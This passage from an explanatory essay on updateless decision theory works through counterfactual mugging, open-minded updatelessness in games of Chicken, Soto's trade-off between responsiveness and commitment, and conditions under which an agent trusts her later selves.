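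Under this rule, promises and policies have a weight that a large enough gain can override. Suppose the earlier self valued keeping a promise at 50. The later self keeps it if breaking it would gain her 20, and breaks it if that would gain her 500. If she can keep the promise and still gain more than 450, she does that instead. So she may break a promise to save the whole world, even if the promise is important enough to keep when one life is at stake.

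The rule is also meant to save computation. An agent who wants the best complete policy has to compare all of them. With two acts and two possible observations at each step, there are 128 policies for three steps and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. Diffractor points out that no general shortcut exists, because an environment could reward exactly one policy and punish all the others. One therefore has to assume a simpler environment, for example one where the chances of later observations change in proportion to the chances of the agent's acts. Her beliefs then fit into the much smaller records described earlier, though even those grow exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations could slow the growth, but there is no principled method yet for choosing the groups.

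The rule has no proof that it works well. Diffractor was looking for an algorithm that could be proved to work well, and reports not quite succeeding. The argument for deferring to better-informed selves also fails when an observer rewards early commitments. UDT1.01's correction for such cases depends on the earlier self's estimate of how badly her later self will choose.

### Judging everything by a first prior

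A fully updateless agent judges every policy by the beliefs she started with. She can still use evidence, because the best policy may involve acting differently on different evidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) gives an example based on counterfactual mugging. The predictor uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives her $100 if she would have paid on heads. Before the toss that counts, he shows her some practice tosses.

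Suppose all ten practice tosses land heads, so the chance of heads on the next toss is 11/12. If the predictor asks what she would have done after seeing these same practice tosses, a policy of paying is worth

−10 × 11/12 + 100 × 1/12 ≈ −0.83

She should refuse, as she should whenever the chance of heads exceeds 10/11. But suppose that on tails he pays with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses she might have seen. The practice tosses she did see then tell her nothing about how often he will be in a position to reward her. Over all the cases, the coin lands tails half the time, so the policy of paying after ten heads is worth

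−10 × 11/12 + 100 × 1/2 ≈ 40.83

She should pay. By the same initial beliefs, she should act on the evidence when the predictor takes it into account and disregard it when he doesn't. How far an agent should update therefore depends partly on what the predictor models.

All this assumes that her first prior is good. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a prior that includes Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone with a policy of updating in the ordinary way. Suppose she starts with a 1% probability of being there and the reward is $1,000,000. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, refusing is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, while paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950 ≈ $4,900. She therefore refuses to pay on Earth, however much evidence she gets that the lizards don't exist.

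A commenter replied that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem, since someone might start with a strong belief in a god who rewards people for not eating apples. Demski answered that such a person can at least become less confident as evidence comes in, whereas only the initial probability matters to a fully updateless agent. An agent who wants to learn has to start with a broad range of possibilities, many of them as odd as Lizard World.

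### Letting old uncertainty expire

One remedy is to update after a delay. Under a condition that *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* calls eventual learning, the agent acts on a prior that includes everything she had learned up to some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. Suppose the predictor comes back every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. A fully updateless agent pays him forever, while an agent with a one-year delay pays for a year and then stops. If he tosses a new coin each week, the agent with the delay keeps paying, because each toss is recent.

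But before the single toss, she would have wanted to commit to paying every week, because each week's arrangement was worth $4,950. She therefore has a reason to commit not to act on what she later learns. Demski does not claim that rationality requires eventual learning, and uses the idea mainly to show how UDT can conflict with learning.

Another remedy treats the branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 on each branch and the predictor will come five times. If she maximises the product of her final wealth on the two branches, she should pay twice.

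| Times she pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who maximised expected money would pay all five times. The product limits how much one branch can sacrifice for the other. But the result assumes that each branch would have nothing if they failed to agree. If each would keep its $500, the tails branch could only lose by paying and would refuse from the start. Demski accepts that the tails branch has no motive to bargain over a single mugging, but suggests that it might agree as part of a larger deal among many possibilities.

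Demski's own reason for allowing some updating is that people don't know which prior they endorse. Suppose programmers building an updateless computer know exactly what people value but have two candidates for the right prior, and using the wrong one would be a catastrophe. They would want the computer to find out which is right and act on it, instead of permanently compromising between the two. Someone who is unsure of her own prior has the same reason to revise it. One critic replied that this update isn't safe either, since another agent might punish her for making it. It seems impossible to identify in advance a kind of learning that no one could use against her.

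### Possibilities nobody had thought of

A prior can also leave something out. The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses agents who later become aware of a possibility they had never considered. Its main example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver moves first and can predict what Alice will do. He swerves if he foresees that she would dare even after seeing him dare, and otherwise he dares. Some drivers, however, are reckless and always dare. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for daring when the other swerves, 1 for swerving when the other dares, and −9 for a crash), and a probability *r* that he is reckless, her policies are worth

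Daring whatever he does: 5(1 − *r*) − 9*r* = 5 − 14*r*

Swerving if he dares: 1

Daring is better if *r* is below 2/7, or about 29%.

Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that the other driver might be reckless. She plans to dare and expects a payoff of 5. Then she sees him dare and realizes he might be reckless. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to recklessness at the outset, and follows the policy that would have been best under that revised prior. If that probability is 40%, she swerves.

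If the answer is 10%, however, she still dares, because the policy of daring would have been worth 3.6. She does so even though she can now tell that this driver is reckless and that she is about to crash. Being open-minded corrects an incomplete prior, but it does not prevent the losses that updateless agents accept on unlucky branches.

Other people may also exploit Alice's willingness to revise her policy. If her revised probability is 40%, an ordinary driver can foresee that she will swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers. He can dare in order to put the idea in her head, and she then gets 1 from him instead of 5. She could protect herself by refusing to revise her policy whenever someone might exploit the revision. But by her revised prior, daring is worth 5 − 14 × 0.4 = −0.6, which is less than the 1 she gets by swerving. If she follows *open-minded updatelessness*, she therefore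 prefers the policy that others can exploit.

The proposal still needs a way to set the revised prior. According to one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, the agent should keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities she already knew about. Critics object that a new possibility may affect the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose a woman hears a knock and thinks it is three times as likely to be the postman as the neighbour. If it then occurs to her that today may be a public holiday, when there is no post, she should lower that ratio.

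### Soto's trade-off

There are many intermediate positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing. An agent updates on a fact, in this sense, if she would have acted differently had the fact been different. With three facts, she has eight possible commitments, from updating on all three to updating on none. Some of these are neither more nor less updateless than others. For example, she might ignore the result of a coin toss but respond to the weather, or do the reverse.

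In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto argues that the choice between these positions involves a trade-off. An agent who lets her act depend on a fact can respond well to it, but she loses strategic strength because others may exploit her response. For example, in a game of Chicken, a driver who will swerve if the other goes straight can avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will go straight.

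Updateless agents can still both commit too early. Suppose each driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the other has already committed to daring, and that otherwise the other will give way to a commitment. Each then values committing at 5 − 14 × 0.2 = 2.2, compared with 1 for staying responsive. So both commit, and both get −9. Each chose the better policy by her own prior, but nothing ensured that their priors were compatible.

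Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because she can learn anything and then react as her past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, and says that the trade-off concerns which facts her acts should depend on, not which facts she should know. She can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned. If she decides beforehand, she has to rely on her prior.

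Soto was responding to the idea that superintelligent AI systems will coordinate easily because they will be updateless. Greater intelligence would help each side find ways to cooperate, but also ways to get a larger share for itself. A Go player who improves will find it easier to beat a given opponent, but no easier to beat an exact copy of herself. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most such systems would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate without trouble.

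A commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on observations. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, so they should feel less pressure to commit before they have thought. They would pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging, but not in the version with a digit of pi once they had calculated the digit. The commenter accepts that loss. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, and points out that an agent who follows the proposal could still lose to others who don't. The second objection is more serious, because even an agent who settled on a line for herself could not make her opponents adopt it.

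### When one self can trust another

An agent who expects her later self to choose badly has a reason to change how that self will decide. Demski and colleagues say that one self trusts another if she would not prefer to modify the other if she could. They look for conditions under which an agent who follows UDT trusts her later selves.

An agent who follows the version of UDT that ranks whole policies never strictly prefers to rewire herself, provided that results depend only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewiring herself to act differently later, another policy prescribes the new act from the start. The two policies produce the same outward behaviour, so they are worth the same. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation at the beginning, and no self has to rely on another's judgement. A more realistic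 theorem would let an agent trust her later self without being able to predict what that self will do.

The original version of UDT, which ranks single acts, comes closer to this, but agents who follow it can have good reason to distrust themselves. In the earlier game, an agent is paid only if she would have chosen the same amount whichever way a coin landed. If her selves on heads and on tails each expect the other to choose $10, both will choose $10 instead of $20, and they would benefit from being rewired.

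Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewire herself if she has no coordination problems of this kind. They then prove a similar result in which she knows only that her later self will follow the same procedure, not which act she will choose. The second proof lets her rewire only one later choice at a time. It also assumes that she values her later choice at least as highly as she would if she had already found the best act herself. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. This assumption, much like the trust in later beliefs that Good's theorem needs, includes much of what one would like to explain.

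Both versions also assume that making a choice in advance has the same results as making it later. A commenter on Demski's earlier defence doubted that this holds in practice. Someone who programs a machine today makes a decision that correlates mainly with other people's decisions. If the machine makes the choice a thousand years later, its decision may correlate mainly with those of other advanced machines. The programmer may therefore prefer to fix the choice now, even if she and the machine have the same goals and follow the same theory. Demski agreed that a theorem would need an assumption to exclude such cases, but thought the theorem could still be a useful test of whether a theory behaves sensibly in easier ones.

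A further problem is that an agent who learns by thinking may start with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics. Demski and colleagues want her to act as if she had updated on her later calculations unless she has a good reason not to. They suggest several extra constraints on her beliefs that might make this possible, but it is still a conjecture that these constraints are enough for her to trust her later selves.
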